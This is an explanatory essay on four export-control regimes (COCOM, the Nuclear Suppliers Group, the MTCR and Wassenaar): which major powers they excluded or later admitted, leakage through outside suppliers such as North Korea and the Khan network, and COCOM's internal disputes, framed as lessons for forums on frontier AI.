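# Export-Control Regimes That Excluded or Later Admitted Major Powers, and What They Imply for Frontier AI Forums

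## Four export-control regimes and who was outside them

An export-control regime is a group of governments that agree on which goods and technologies to restrict and apply the restrictions through their own national laws. The United States and its European allies formed the first lasting peacetime regime in 1949, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Governments have since formed others for nuclear equipment, missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials. Many of the restricted goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, as jet engines and computers do. These regimes have rarely included every country that makes the goods they restrict.

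The same problem now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build the leading models, but several of the forums where governments discuss them leave out one country or the other. Designers of such a forum have to judge how much it can achieve without the missing country and when to let that country in. The older regimes offer more than 75 years of evidence on both points.

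### Why governments restrict exports together

A government can also restrict exports on its own, and for some purposes that is enough. Casey (2023) points out in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report to the US Congress, that some controls aim only to keep a country's own firms out of a trade or to signal disapproval. For example, the United States restricted sales of voice-print analysers to governments that imprison dissidents, and the rule served its purpose even if those governments could buy similar equipment elsewhere.

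Most export controls aim to deny the buyer a product, and a single country can usually do little alone to achieve this. The common obstacle is foreign availability, which means that producers not bound by the control make a comparable product. Buyers in a friendly country can also re-export goods to a forbidden one. A control may still have some effect in these conditions, since losing one seller can raise the price the buyer pays.

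Acting alone also costs more. Domestic exporters lose sales to foreign rivals, and customers who come to see a country as an unreliable supplier may develop their own products. Nobody has measured the total well. The Congressional Research Service, for which Casey writes, reviewed the studies in 2000 and found estimates of the direct loss ranging from 0.007 to 0.2 per cent of US GDP. The longer-term effects were even more uncertain.

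Two further reasons matter more to smaller countries than to the United States. First, through a shared forum, each government learns what its neighbours will refuse to sell, so it need not fear that a neighbour is secretly taking the business. Second, many governments lack the legal power to act alone. Casey notes that the laws of several US allies allow controls only where an international arrangement supports them. Japanese officials, for instance, may restrict exports mainly to maintain international peace and security or to carry out an agreement that Japan has signed. For these countries, the regime's list is the legal ground for refusing a sale.

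### How a regime works

A regime's main product is its control list, which sets out the items members agree to restrict. Technical experts from member governments draft the entries, and the members adopt them by consensus, so any single member can block a decision. When members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group consider a dual-use item, they ask whether countries seeking nuclear weapons have tried to obtain it, whether governments can control it, and whether controlling it would be useful. Entries often set a numerical threshold. For example, the most tightly restricted category of missiles covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

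The list binds exporters only after their government writes it into national law, which can take a while. In September 2026 the European Commission added certain chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips to the European Union's own list, partly to match decisions that members of three regimes had taken in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). A company must then apply to its government for a licence to export a listed item, and that government alone decides. Members of the nuclear and missile regimes have also agreed to require a licence for unlisted goods when the buyer may intend them for a nuclear weapon or a missile programme, so that buyers cannot escape the rules by ordering something just below the threshold.

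Members share information, above all about sales they have refused. Members of the nuclear and missile regimes have agreed that if one of them reports a refusal, the others will consult it before approving the same sale. Otherwise, a refusal by one government would move the sale to another country.

None of the four regimes described below is based on a treaty or has any power to punish. The missile regime has no common system for checking what members do. By the MTCR's own account, members raise any doubts with one another bilaterally. Any penalties come from national governments, which can prosecute firms under their own laws. The United States also backs the missile rules with a sanctions law. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* contrasts this with the lower profile that other members keep.

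### The four regimes

**COCOM.** The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls grew out of informal talks in Paris in October 1949, and a declassified CIA paper dates the decision to make it permanent to January 1950. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They restricted sales to the Soviet Union, its Eastern European allies, China and other communist states. NATO governments had concluded in the early 1950s that they could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and conventional weapons and would have to rely on better technology. Wallerstein and Snyder argue in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that this choice committed them to keeping the technology from the other side. COCOM never published its lists. A member that wanted to sell the most sensitive goods to a forbidden destination needed every other member's consent,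 a veto that no later regime has given its members. The members closed COCOM on 31 March 1994.

**The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).** India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which showed that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, responded by agreeing common conditions for nuclear exports. The group lists these seven as participants from 1974 but dates its creation to 1975. Its members keep a "trigger list" of items made specially for nuclear use, whose export triggers a requirement for international inspection in the receiving country. Since 1992 they have also controlled nuclear-related dual-use goods. They now supply trigger-list items to a country without recognised nuclear weapons only if it accepts full-scope safeguards, which means international inspection of all its nuclear activities. The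 NSG has 48 participating governments.

**The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).** The G7 countries announced this regime in April 1987, after talks that began in 1983. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to exports in the most restricted category, whatever the buyer's purpose, and ban the export of factories that make missiles in that category. The MTCR has 35 members. It also has adherents, states that promise to follow a regime's rules without being members. The members formally recognise Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents.

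**The Wassenaar Arrangement** has covered conventional arms and related dual-use goods since 1996. Its 33 founders were all 17 COCOM members, six countries that had cooperated with COCOM without joining it, and ten others, including Russia. It now has 42 members. The regime describes itself as not directed against any state or group of states. Members report certain sales and refusals to one another every six months, but each decides for itself whether to sell.

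Casey calls COCOM "restricted", because its members limited entry to states with common interests, and the other three "conditionally open", because any state may apply. But existing members must agree by consensus to admit a newcomer. Bromley and Maletta (2026), writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report that China applied in the 2000s to join the MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, a separate regime for chemical and biological exports dating from 1985. All three applications stalled over members' doubts about China's export record.

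In the table, "major powers" means the United States, Russia (the Soviet Union before 1991), China, India, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan. The NSG and MTCR dates come from the regimes' own membership lists. The COCOM dates come from *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, and India's Wassenaar date comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

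| Regime | Technology covered | Founders | Major powers outside at the start | Major powers admitted later | Major powers still outside in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM (1949–1994) | Arms, nuclear items, dual-use industrial goods | United States, United Kingdom, France, Italy, Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg | Soviet Union, China, India, West Germany, Japan | West Germany (1950), Japan (1953) | Russia, China and India were outside when it closed |
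| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1974–75) | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology; related dual-use goods | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan | China, India | China (2004) | India |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Missiles, rockets, drones; their parts and technology | United States, United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Italy, Canada, Japan | Soviet Union, China, India | Russia (1995), India (2016) | China |
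| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Conventional arms; related dual-use goods | 33 states, including the United States, Russia and all former COCOM members | China, India | India (2017) | China |

None of the four regimes has ever included all eight powers. Russia now belongs to every surviving regime in the table, and China belongs to only one.

### Targets and outside suppliers

The "outside" columns include both targets, which are states the members intend to deny the controlled technology, and outside suppliers, which make that technology but do not belong to the regime.

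The Soviet Union was COCOM's main target and was excluded for that reason. Sweden was an outside supplier that stayed out to protect its neutrality, and no member wanted to deny it goods out of concern about its intentions. The Office of Technology Assessment named Sweden and Switzerland as major alternative sources of some products on COCOM's lists and described their cooperation with COCOM as informal and somewhat unpredictable. China was both a target of the missile regime and an outside supplier. Members restricted missile technology going to China, which made long-range missiles and could sell them to buyers the members refused.

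How the members should treat an absent country depends on whether it is a supplier, a target, or both. Admitting an outside supplier closes a gap in the controls, and the members lose little. Admitting a target gives it a say over rules meant to constrain it, and perhaps easier access to the technology. If a country is both, the members have to weigh closing the gap against giving that access, and they may reasonably disagree. A narrow membership makes the choice harder to put off because, as Casey observes, tight coordination among too few suppliers makes any hostile supplier outside the group more important.

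Each label describes a country's relation to one regime at one time. In 1975 the Soviet Union was COCOM's principal target, but it was also a founding participant in the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it shared the American interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. Russia, the Soviet Union's successor, helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement two years after COCOM closed.

The official texts of the three later regimes do not name their targets. But when the Wassenaar Arrangement began, Lynn Davis, the US under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said that every participating country had national policies against supplying arms and sensitive technology for military use to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. She said the United States would insist on such policies when it considered new members.

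### Legitimacy, compliance and leakage

A regime can do well by one standard and badly by another, so it helps to keep three of them apart.

Legitimacy is whether states, including those with no seat, accept the regime's right to set the rules. Non-members show acceptance when they copy the control list into their own law, pledge to follow the guidelines, or ask to join. Legitimacy is weaker where outsiders denounce the regime as a suppliers' cartel or organise trade among themselves to get around it. Opinion inside member countries also matters. Casey stresses that controls depend on acceptance by the firms that must obey them, whose employees sometimes report illegal sales. These signs are not conclusive. A state may copy a list because it needs one quickly, and many non-members use the regimes' lists to meet a 2004 UN Security Council requirement to keep weapons of mass destruction from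 non-state groups. A state may also apply to join in the hope of easier access to technology, although the MTCR's members insist that membership gives no right to buy it.

Compliance is whether states do what they promised, as members or by separate pledge. A state complies well when its law matches the control list, its licensing officers refuse licenses when the guidelines call for it, and its prosecutors pursue firms that cheat. Approving a forbidden sale or ignoring one is a failure of compliance. Evidence of compliance is thin because no regime has inspectors and governments dislike exposing their allies. The Office of Technology Assessment found that officials treated records of COCOM violations as highly sensitive, so a short list of known breaches is weak evidence that members complied. Compliance also depends on how much a state promised. A Wassenaar member that sells something another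 member has refused to sell may have broken no rule, whereas a COCOM member that sold a strictly embargoed item without permission had broken one.

Leakage is controlled capability that still reaches a target, whether from outside suppliers or from members. One form is diversion, in which a member's goods are sent on to a forbidden destination, usually through a third country. Full compliance with COCOM's rules would not have stopped leakage from Sweden, which had not agreed to follow them. The strongest evidence of leakage is a controlled part found inside a target's weapon, or the target's own purchasing records, such as the 1979–1981 Soviet shopping list for Western technology that French intelligence obtained. Trade statistics are weaker evidence because smugglers mislabel goods.

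Every regime has some leakage, so a fair test compares what the target obtained, at what price and after what delay, with what it would have bought on an open market. If the target learns to make the item itself, that does not count as leakage, but the control has still stopped working. According to a study of India's space programme that Casey quotes, learning to do so takes fifteen to twenty years of heavy investment.

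## Estimating how much an outside supplier can undo

Governments planning a regime need a rough estimate of leakage before they decide whom to invite. For each item on a draft list, they have to find out who makes it, judge whether an outsider's version is good enough for the target, and estimate how fast the outsider could make more. They also need to estimate how much the target will obtain through diversion from members' own firms.

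COCOM's members tried a version of the first step in the 1980s. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter in a 1987 report by a US National Academies panel, describes how a COCOM subcommittee sorted some 20 outside countries by their aims and their export controls. South Korea shared COCOM's aims but lacked adequate controls. Sweden and Switzerland did not share the aims but applied some controls, and Singapore, Malaysia and India applied few or none. Planners would also need to know what each country can make, since a country that makes good machine tools may make poor computers.

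Whether an outside supplier's product is good enough depends on what the target needs it for. A weapons designer may manage with a product that commercial customers would reject. How quickly outside suppliers will expand is harder to judge, because the control itself gives them a reason to grow. The panel warned that a country might choose to stay outside and freely sell what the members refuse to sell.

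### The foreign-availability test in US law

The United States turned the first three steps into a legal test. In 1977 Congress told the president not to control goods that the Soviet bloc could freely obtain elsewhere, unless national security required it. The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept this rule, and amendments in 1985 gave the Commerce Department a dedicated office to apply it. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which works for Congress, sets out the four conditions for a finding of foreign availability:

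- The foreign product is outside US export controls, which in practice means that it contains no controlled American parts.
- Its quality is comparable to that of the American product, judged by the features that led the government to control it.
- At least one forbidden country can actually obtain it.
- The quantity is large enough to meet the target's military needs, so that American sales would add little.

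If a product met all four conditions, the Commerce Department had to stop requiring a licence unless the president intervened. A president who kept the control had to negotiate with the supplying country to end the supply. If the talks did not succeed within 18 months at most, the control lapsed.

The test was slow in practice. By July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments that could lead to decontrol and had completed nine. Two led to the decontrol of a product, one for automatic saws that cut silicon wafers and the other for a type of infrared detector. In three, officials decided that the existing rules already did not require a licence, and in the other four they found no adequate foreign supply. The completed cases took 16 months on average, against a standard of 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for almost four years. The department objected that GAO had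 counted too narrowly, since many other assessments had contributed to reviews of the control list.

GAO found two main causes of delay. One was that information was hard to get, because the foreign manufacturer and the Soviet buyer knew the most about foreign supply and neither was likely to help. Officials worked from sales brochures, trade journals and intelligence reports, and assumed a product contained no controlled American parts unless they found evidence that it did. The other cause was disagreement with the Defense Department, which often disputed findings that foreign supply existed but had never opposed a finding that it did not. Because disputes kept controls in place, the small number of positive findings is weak evidence that outside supply was rare. By January 1988 the Commerce Department had published four more, covering ship propellers, wire-bonding machines, precision grinders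 and a herbicide.

A positive finding did not by itself allow sales to the Soviet bloc, because the United States also sought COCOM's agreement. That took eight months for the wafer saws. Exporters had little reason to ask for a determination, and GAO told Congress that few firms or industry advisory committees had done so.

As of June 2026, the test remains in US regulations, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. It covers only items that the government controls for national security reasons. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, officials still have 90 days to decide cases that an advisory committee certifies, but no deadline for cases that the Commerce Department starts itself.

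### A simple formula for denial

The American test covers foreign supply but not diversion. A simple formula combines the two. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Let r be the share of the members' lost sales that outsiders replace, and let d be the share of the remainder that the target obtains by diversion. Then:

denial achieved = (1 − r)(1 − d)

Suppose a target wants 100 machines and the members refuse to sell it any. If r is 0.3, outsiders supply 30. If d is 0.2, diversion provides 14 of the remaining 70. The target goes without 56 machines, so the denial is 0.56. The table shows the effect of members halving diversion when the outside supplier is weak and when it is strong.

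| r | d | Machines from outsiders | Machines from diversion | Machines denied | Denial achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 14 | 56 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 | 7 | 63 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 90 | 2 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 | 1 | 9 | 0.09 |

Better policing denies the target seven more machines when the outside supplier is weak, but only one more when it is strong. Members facing a strong supplier would gain more from winning it over, since cutting r from 0.9 to 0.8 while d stays at 0.2 doubles the denial, from 0.08 to 0.16. A small cut in r raises denial by (1 − d) times the size of the cut, and a small cut in d raises it by (1 − r) times, so equal cuts help more in the larger of the two shares. However, one cut may be much harder to make than the other, because one requires diplomatic concessions and the other customs inspections.

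The 1987 panel similarly concluded from COCOM's experience that it could probably control effectively only items that few friendly non-members had learned to make. Some friendly countries had promised not to re-export goods from COCOM members but had mostly refused to control what their own factories produced. The agreements with European neutrals such as Sweden and Switzerland had this gap. In the formula's terms, these promises lowered d but left r almost unchanged. The panel therefore wanted COCOM to keep adjusting its list to the cooperation it had obtained, with full reviews perhaps every two years instead of every four.

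The formula's largest omission is time. It treats a machine that reaches the target five years late the same as one that arrives at once, although a five-year delay may be all the members hoped for. It also omits price, so it records no denial when a target pays smugglers double for a computer, even though the target then has less to spend on other things.

The formula also does not distinguish important items from trivial ones. The panel thought that losing a few units of most products mattered little, because copying them was difficult without the right factories and skills. It made an exception for what it called keystone equipment, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, which the Soviet Union had bought legally. A factory could use a few of those machines to make large quantities of other hardware.

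### How the Soviet Union obtained Western technology

It is hard to put real numbers into the formula even where the evidence is unusually good. In 1981 a Soviet intelligence officer code-named Farewell passed records of the Soviet campaign to acquire Western technology to French intelligence. The US government drew on them in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The CIA probably prepared the report, though it does not name the agency responsible. Robert Gates, then a deputy director of the CIA, remarked in a covering letter, since declassified as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, that the recipient might find the graphics and style familiar.

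The Soviet Union ran two programmes. In the first, weapons designers requested particular documents or sample products, and a state commission divided the requests among the intelligence services and other bodies, such as the Ministry of Foreign Trade. These collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests between 1976 and 1980, of which the Soviet intelligence services and their East European partners met roughly 60 to 70 per cent. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that the collectors met about a third of all requests each year, wholly or partly. The panel's chapter *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* puts the share fully met over the five years at half.

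The formula needs a third term for espionage, because export controls do not stop spies and an engineer has to obtain a blueprint only once. Without that term, it suggests that the West denied the Soviet Union between half and two-thirds of what it wanted, which is probably too high. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter, collected by intelligence officers, saved their radar designers about five years of work. The panel judged espionage to be the largest channel of loss, ahead of diversion and legal purchases.

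Diversion mattered most in the second programme, which bought equipment in bulk for Soviet factories. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the Soviet Union acquired from the early 1970s to the early 1980s, though some of it was not under export controls. It also identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that had diverted goods. The West German trader Richard Mueller at one time ran more than 75 companies. In 1983 his front firms in South Africa and West Germany bought seven large American computers for the Soviet Union, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment in transit.

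None of these figures gives a value for d, because nobody knew how many machines the Soviet Union wanted and could not get. The panel's finding that about 70 per cent of the items the Soviets acquired were under some form of export control has the same problem, since it covers only the goods that got through. The panel also warned that Soviet officials had reason to exaggerate their successes to their superiors.

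The two American studies disagreed about what the acquisitions achieved. The Office of the Secretary of Defense credited Western equipment with cutting the Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985. The panel put the lag at 5–10 years for most dual-use technology and saw no sign that it was closing. Scope may explain part of the difference, since one figure covers a single industry and the other is an average of many. The panel added that reliance on ageing Western equipment might have widened the gap. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* suggests this could happen because engineers who study an imported machine did not design it, so they may struggle to develop it further.

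The National Academies panel's summary, *Balancing the National Interest*, concludes that controls slowed Soviet acquisition and made it more expensive. The evidence for the added expense is firmer, because the Soviet commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year in the late 1970s, roughly $1.4 billion at the time, for buying samples and documents.

### North Korean missile exports

North Korea was a supplier that no regime would admit. According to *Missile Issue Brief*, it worked with Egypt to copy the short-range Soviet Scud-B missile and became a prominent arms exporter in the 1980s. It entered the world market for ballistic missiles in 1987, the year the G7 announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. 38 North's *North Korea's Shrinking Role in the Global Missile Market* (2011) ranks it as the leading exporter from then on, ahead of Russia and China.

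Pollack's *Ballistic Trajectory* (2011) reconstructs missile deliveries from US government data. Developing countries received about 1,200 ballistic missile systems between 1987 and 2009, and North Korea supplied more than 40 per cent of them. Its customers were Iran, Syria, Egypt, Libya, Yemen, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan. These figures are rough because the US data round most deliveries to the nearest ten and do not name North Korea, which Pollack identifies as the only likely exporter in a residual category.

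Nearly 90 per cent of deliveries took place before 1994. After that, North Korea supplied almost two-thirds of a much smaller total. This does not mean that r = 0.65, because North Korea's share of the remaining sales is not the share of the members' lost sales that it replaced, and most of the fall in sales had other causes. Pollack attributes it mainly to weaker demand. Some buyers had learned to make their own missiles, others had all they wanted, and American pressure discouraged a few. US officials credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, a programme for intercepting weapons cargoes, but deliveries did not change meaningfully after it began in 2003.

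The value of r also depends on which missile the buyer wanted. Pollack finds that the regime, together with China's parallel promises, reduced the range and sophistication of the missiles that developing countries could buy. North Korea still sold older liquid-fuelled models. So r was close to 1 for a government that would accept a Scud, and much lower for one that wanted an accurate modern missile. Sometimes the replacement was more dangerous than the missile refused. When the United States would not sell Saudi Arabia the short-range Lance, the Saudis bought intermediate-range missiles from China.

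North Korea also sold the technology to produce missiles. The formula cannot represent this because it treats the number of suppliers as fixed. Iran and Pakistan largely stopped needing complete missiles from abroad, and Iran offered at least one type for export. Seizures of North Korean missile parts and materials peaked between 1996 and 2000, when the country's sales of complete missiles were lowest. Each sale of production technology could create another outside supplier, which is a good reason for the missile regime's ban on exporting factories for items in its most restricted category.

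The regime still had successes elsewhere. In *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, Spector (2018) lists among them the end of a joint missile project by Argentina, Egypt and Iraq in 1990 and the closure of programmes in Brazil and South Africa. He considers its worst setbacks to be the growth of missile forces in Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which were outside the regime, and in India, which did not join until 2016. He also notes that export controls could not reach much of the cooperation between Iran and North Korea.

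The United States tried to reduce r by negotiating with North Korea directly. *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, published by the National Committee on North Korea, a US non-governmental group, records five rounds of missile talks between 1996 and 2000. In 1999 a policy review by William Perry, a former defence secretary, recommended a deal covering the development and sale of missiles. The North Korean leader, Kim Jong Il, signalled in July 2000 that he was willing to make a deal, but the two governments never concluded one.

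### The Khan network

Pakistan, another outsider, traded with North Korea. By 1999, according to Pollack, the laboratory of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan was offering missiles based on North Korean technology. Khan is better known for selling uranium enrichment technology. His network depended on firms in Nuclear Suppliers Group countries as well as on Pakistan, which has never been a member.

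In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took home designs for its centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate the type of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. Pakistani buyers then ordered parts from firms in the Netherlands, Switzerland, West Germany and Britain. Many of these sales broke no rule, because the group did not control dual-use goods until 1992. A British company, for example, shipped inverters that regulate a centrifuge's speed before the British government restricted them. The formula does not count such sales because they are neither diversion nor supply from outsiders.

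From the late 1980s the network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya's order was too large to fill from Pakistan's stock of parts. A Malaysian workshop made some components, suppliers in Turkey, South Africa, Switzerland and Germany provided others, and traders in Dubai forwarded the goods. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the other four countries were members.

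The formula treats r and d as independent, but in this case they were not. The outside supplier needed goods from member states to make its own sales, so better policing by members could have reduced both. In the earlier example, r was 0.9 and d was 0.2, which gave a denial of 0.08. If tighter enforcement cut d to 0.1 and left r unchanged, denial would rise only to 0.09. If it also deprived the outsider of enough parts to bring r down to 0.5, denial would rise to 0.45. Members therefore need to know which parts, materials and tools an outsider buys from them before they conclude that policing their own firms is pointless.

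In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later, before it had built a working enrichment plant. It had been talking to Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure was only part of the reason. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. By then Iran and North Korea had the centrifuge designs, and both went on to enrich uranium in their own plants.

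## Keeping members to the rules: COCOM, 1949–1994

The Khan network showed that firms in a regime's member states can keep supplying a dangerous buyer that the regime excludes. COCOM faced the same problem for more than 40 years. Nearly all its members were military allies, but they disagreed about what to restrict, and some of their firms sold restricted goods anyway.

### Procedures

COCOM may never have had a written founding agreement. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes it as a gentlemen's agreement to follow licensing rules that the members adopted unanimously. The founders created a ministerial body to set policy, but it soon stopped meeting, and mid-level diplomats and technical experts ran the system from Paris. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) puts the permanent staff at about a dozen and the annual budget at roughly $500,000.

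COCOM's members kept its proceedings secret from the Soviet Union and, to a large extent, from their own voters. Italian officials disliked admitting that their country belonged, perhaps because the Italian Communist Party was winning almost a third of the vote. West German officials thought COCOM would collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, since France in particular would not acknowledge it publicly. Secrecy therefore helped hold the group together. It also left exporters guessing why COCOM had refused a sale, and it spared governments public embarrassment when they ignored the rules.

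COCOM had three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Members rarely argued about the first two. The industrial list held the dual-use goods and had three parts. Members embargoed the goods in one part, limited the quantity of those in another, and allowed sales of the rest if the exporting government monitored how the buyer used them.

Delegates met once a week to consider exceptions to the embargo. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could ask the other members to consent to the sale. The rules called for a decision within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension and further weekly ones if the requesting government wished. A government whose request was refused could still declare the sale in its national interest and go ahead. A US official estimated that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often,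 governments kept awkward cases away from COCOM and settled them privately, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

### American aid and the embargo list

At first the United States could press its allies to cooperate because they depended on its money. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's imports from and exports to Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951 (the Battle Act) required the government to stop aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist states, unless the president found that stopping it would clearly harm American security.

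No president ever stopped aid under the Battle Act. This is poor evidence that the allies obeyed, because presidents also wanted to avoid quarrels with them. If COCOM had approved a sale as an exception, the president could cite the approval to justify continuing aid. The act may still have deterred some sales, because the State Department reported the destination, product and value of such shipments to Congress every year.

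By 1955 aid had fallen to about $2.0 billion, and Western Europe's trade with the East had grown to almost $2.5 billion. The embargo list, which had grown from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, also shrank. Members cut it from 265 items to 170 in 1954, and to 118 by July 1958. It then grew again and stayed at roughly 150 to 160 items from the mid-1960s to 1976. Two researchers estimated these counts from published national lists and interviews. The counts are a rough measure of strictness, because one entry may cover a single machine or a whole class of machines.

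Declining aid only partly explains the shorter list. In 1954, when the members made the largest cut, American aid still exceeded the trade by more than $800 million. But the Korean War had ended the year before, and European governments were pressing for a narrower definition of strategic goods. They could secure one because the United States needed their consent to keep any common list.

### Stricter controls on China, 1952–1957

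The members applied tighter controls to China than to the Soviet Union, a gap diplomats called the China differential. They set up a separate China Committee in 1952, while Chinese troops were fighting in Korea, and the gap widened in 1954 when they cut the list for the Soviet bloc but not the one for China.

By 1957 Britain and Japan wanted to close the gap between the allied trade restrictions on China and the looser ones on the Soviet bloc. *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*, a news report from that April in Papers Past, says the United States agreed to relax some of the restrictions on China, but proposed tighter ones on the Soviet bloc in return and kept its own total ban on trade with China. That was not enough for the British government. *Trade with China* (The Press, 1957) reported the government's view that allowing goods to go to Russia but not to China was "farcical".

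After three weeks of talks in the China Committee, the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament on 30 May 1957 that Britain would use the same control lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). The differential, which had put tighter controls on trade with China, ended that year. Britain had announced its decision without waiting for its partners to agree, and it suffered no penalty. The United States still refused to trade with China, so its firms bore the cost of a policy that its allies no longer supported.

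The issue returned in reverse in the 1970s, when West German officials feared that COCOM might fall apart if members began to treat China more generously than the Soviet Union. By 1985 the members no longer saw the two countries as equally threatening. That year they agreed to handle requests for sales to China faster, and COCOM survived.

### Exceptions

The value of approved exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, far faster than inflation. Computers made up 63 per cent of the 1977 total. The table shows the outcomes of requests in two years, based on figures in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*.

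| Outcome | Requests, 1976 | Value, 1976 | Requests, 1977 | Value, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 884 | $162 million | 836 | $214 million |
| Refused | 36 | $24 million | 31 | $19 million |
| Withdrawn | 36 | $187 million | 44 | $9 million |
| Pending | 101 | $73 million | 176 | $74 million |

COCOM refused only about 3 per cent of requests each year, but this may understate how much the procedure restrained exports. In 1976, the requests that governments withdrew were worth more than all those COCOM approved, and some governments may have withdrawn requests because they expected a refusal.

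The United States had the strictest national list, yet it made about half of the successful requests for exceptions between 1971 and 1975 (2,178 of 4,423). American firms led the world in computers, which needed exceptions more often than most goods. By value the American share was smaller, about a quarter in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that COCOM refused that year, and by the study's count COCOM refused no American requests from 1974 to 1977. Allied officials regarded this as hypocrisy. Some suspected that the United States delayed their requests to help its own exporters, especially after GAO found that it took longer than other members to review requests and that its delegates often could not explain why. The National Academies panel looked for evidence of commercial manipulation during its visits to Europe and Asia in the 1980s and found none, but it thought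 the suspicion still did damage.

American firms had their own complaints. A firm that asked COCOM for permission to export could lose an order to one that did not. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. According to Wrubel, the US government first refused, then relented because a French firm was already supplying similar machines, and sent the case to COCOM. COCOM rejected it because France had never admitted to the sales, which the French firm had made without asking COCOM for permission.

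### Re-export controls and the Siberian pipeline

The United States tried to make up for uneven enforcement with controls of its own. Under American law, a French firm that had bought a controlled American product needed a new US licence to resell it abroad. No other member claimed this kind of authority over goods that had already left its territory.

Allied governments saw these re-export controls as an infringement of their sovereignty and a sign of distrust, and several passed laws to block the reach of American rules. The National Academies panel found that foreign firms often ignored the controls, especially when the American part of a product was small. It also doubted that the United States could stop a sale abroad that the seller's own government had failed to stop. The allies also made many equally advanced goods without American parts.

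The quarrel became serious when the United States used the controls for a purpose its allies did not share. In 1962 it had tried to delay a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe by stopping allied sales of large steel pipe. It worked through NATO because it knew Britain would object in COCOM. West Germany made its firms cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not follow. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

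Twenty years later, the dispute was over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban stopped General Electric from supplying the rotors for compressors that West European companies had promised to deliver (Congressional Research Service, 1982). France and West Germany reaffirmed that they would supply the pipeline. According to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), the State Department opposed extending the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees while it was still asking the allies to adopt similar measures.

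In June 1982 Reagan extended US sanctions on oil and gas equipment exports to the Soviet Union to cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees (Reagan 1982, *Statement on the Extension of United States Sanctions*). A European company with no American owner now broke US law if it used an American licence to make a compressor part for the Soviet Union.

The European Community (1982) replied that the rules were unlawful. It argued that a state may normally regulate activity on its own territory and the conduct of its own nationals, and that a company registered and operating in Europe met neither condition. Owning or using American technology did not change a firm's nationality. The Community added that the United States had justified the ban on foreign-policy grounds, without claiming a threat to its national security. American law already forbade US firms to take part in certain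 foreign boycotts, so the US government was demanding from Europeans something it would not accept for its own companies.

When a French firm went ahead, the Commerce Department barred it from receiving any American products, services or technology. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban* reports that Reagan soon reduced the penalties to avoid a serious breach with Europe. In November he lifted the sanctions and said that the allies had agreed to strengthen controls on strategic goods, monitor lending to the Soviet Union and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives (Reagan Library, 1982). France denied being a party to the agreement, according to Ultimate70s' news digest *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982).

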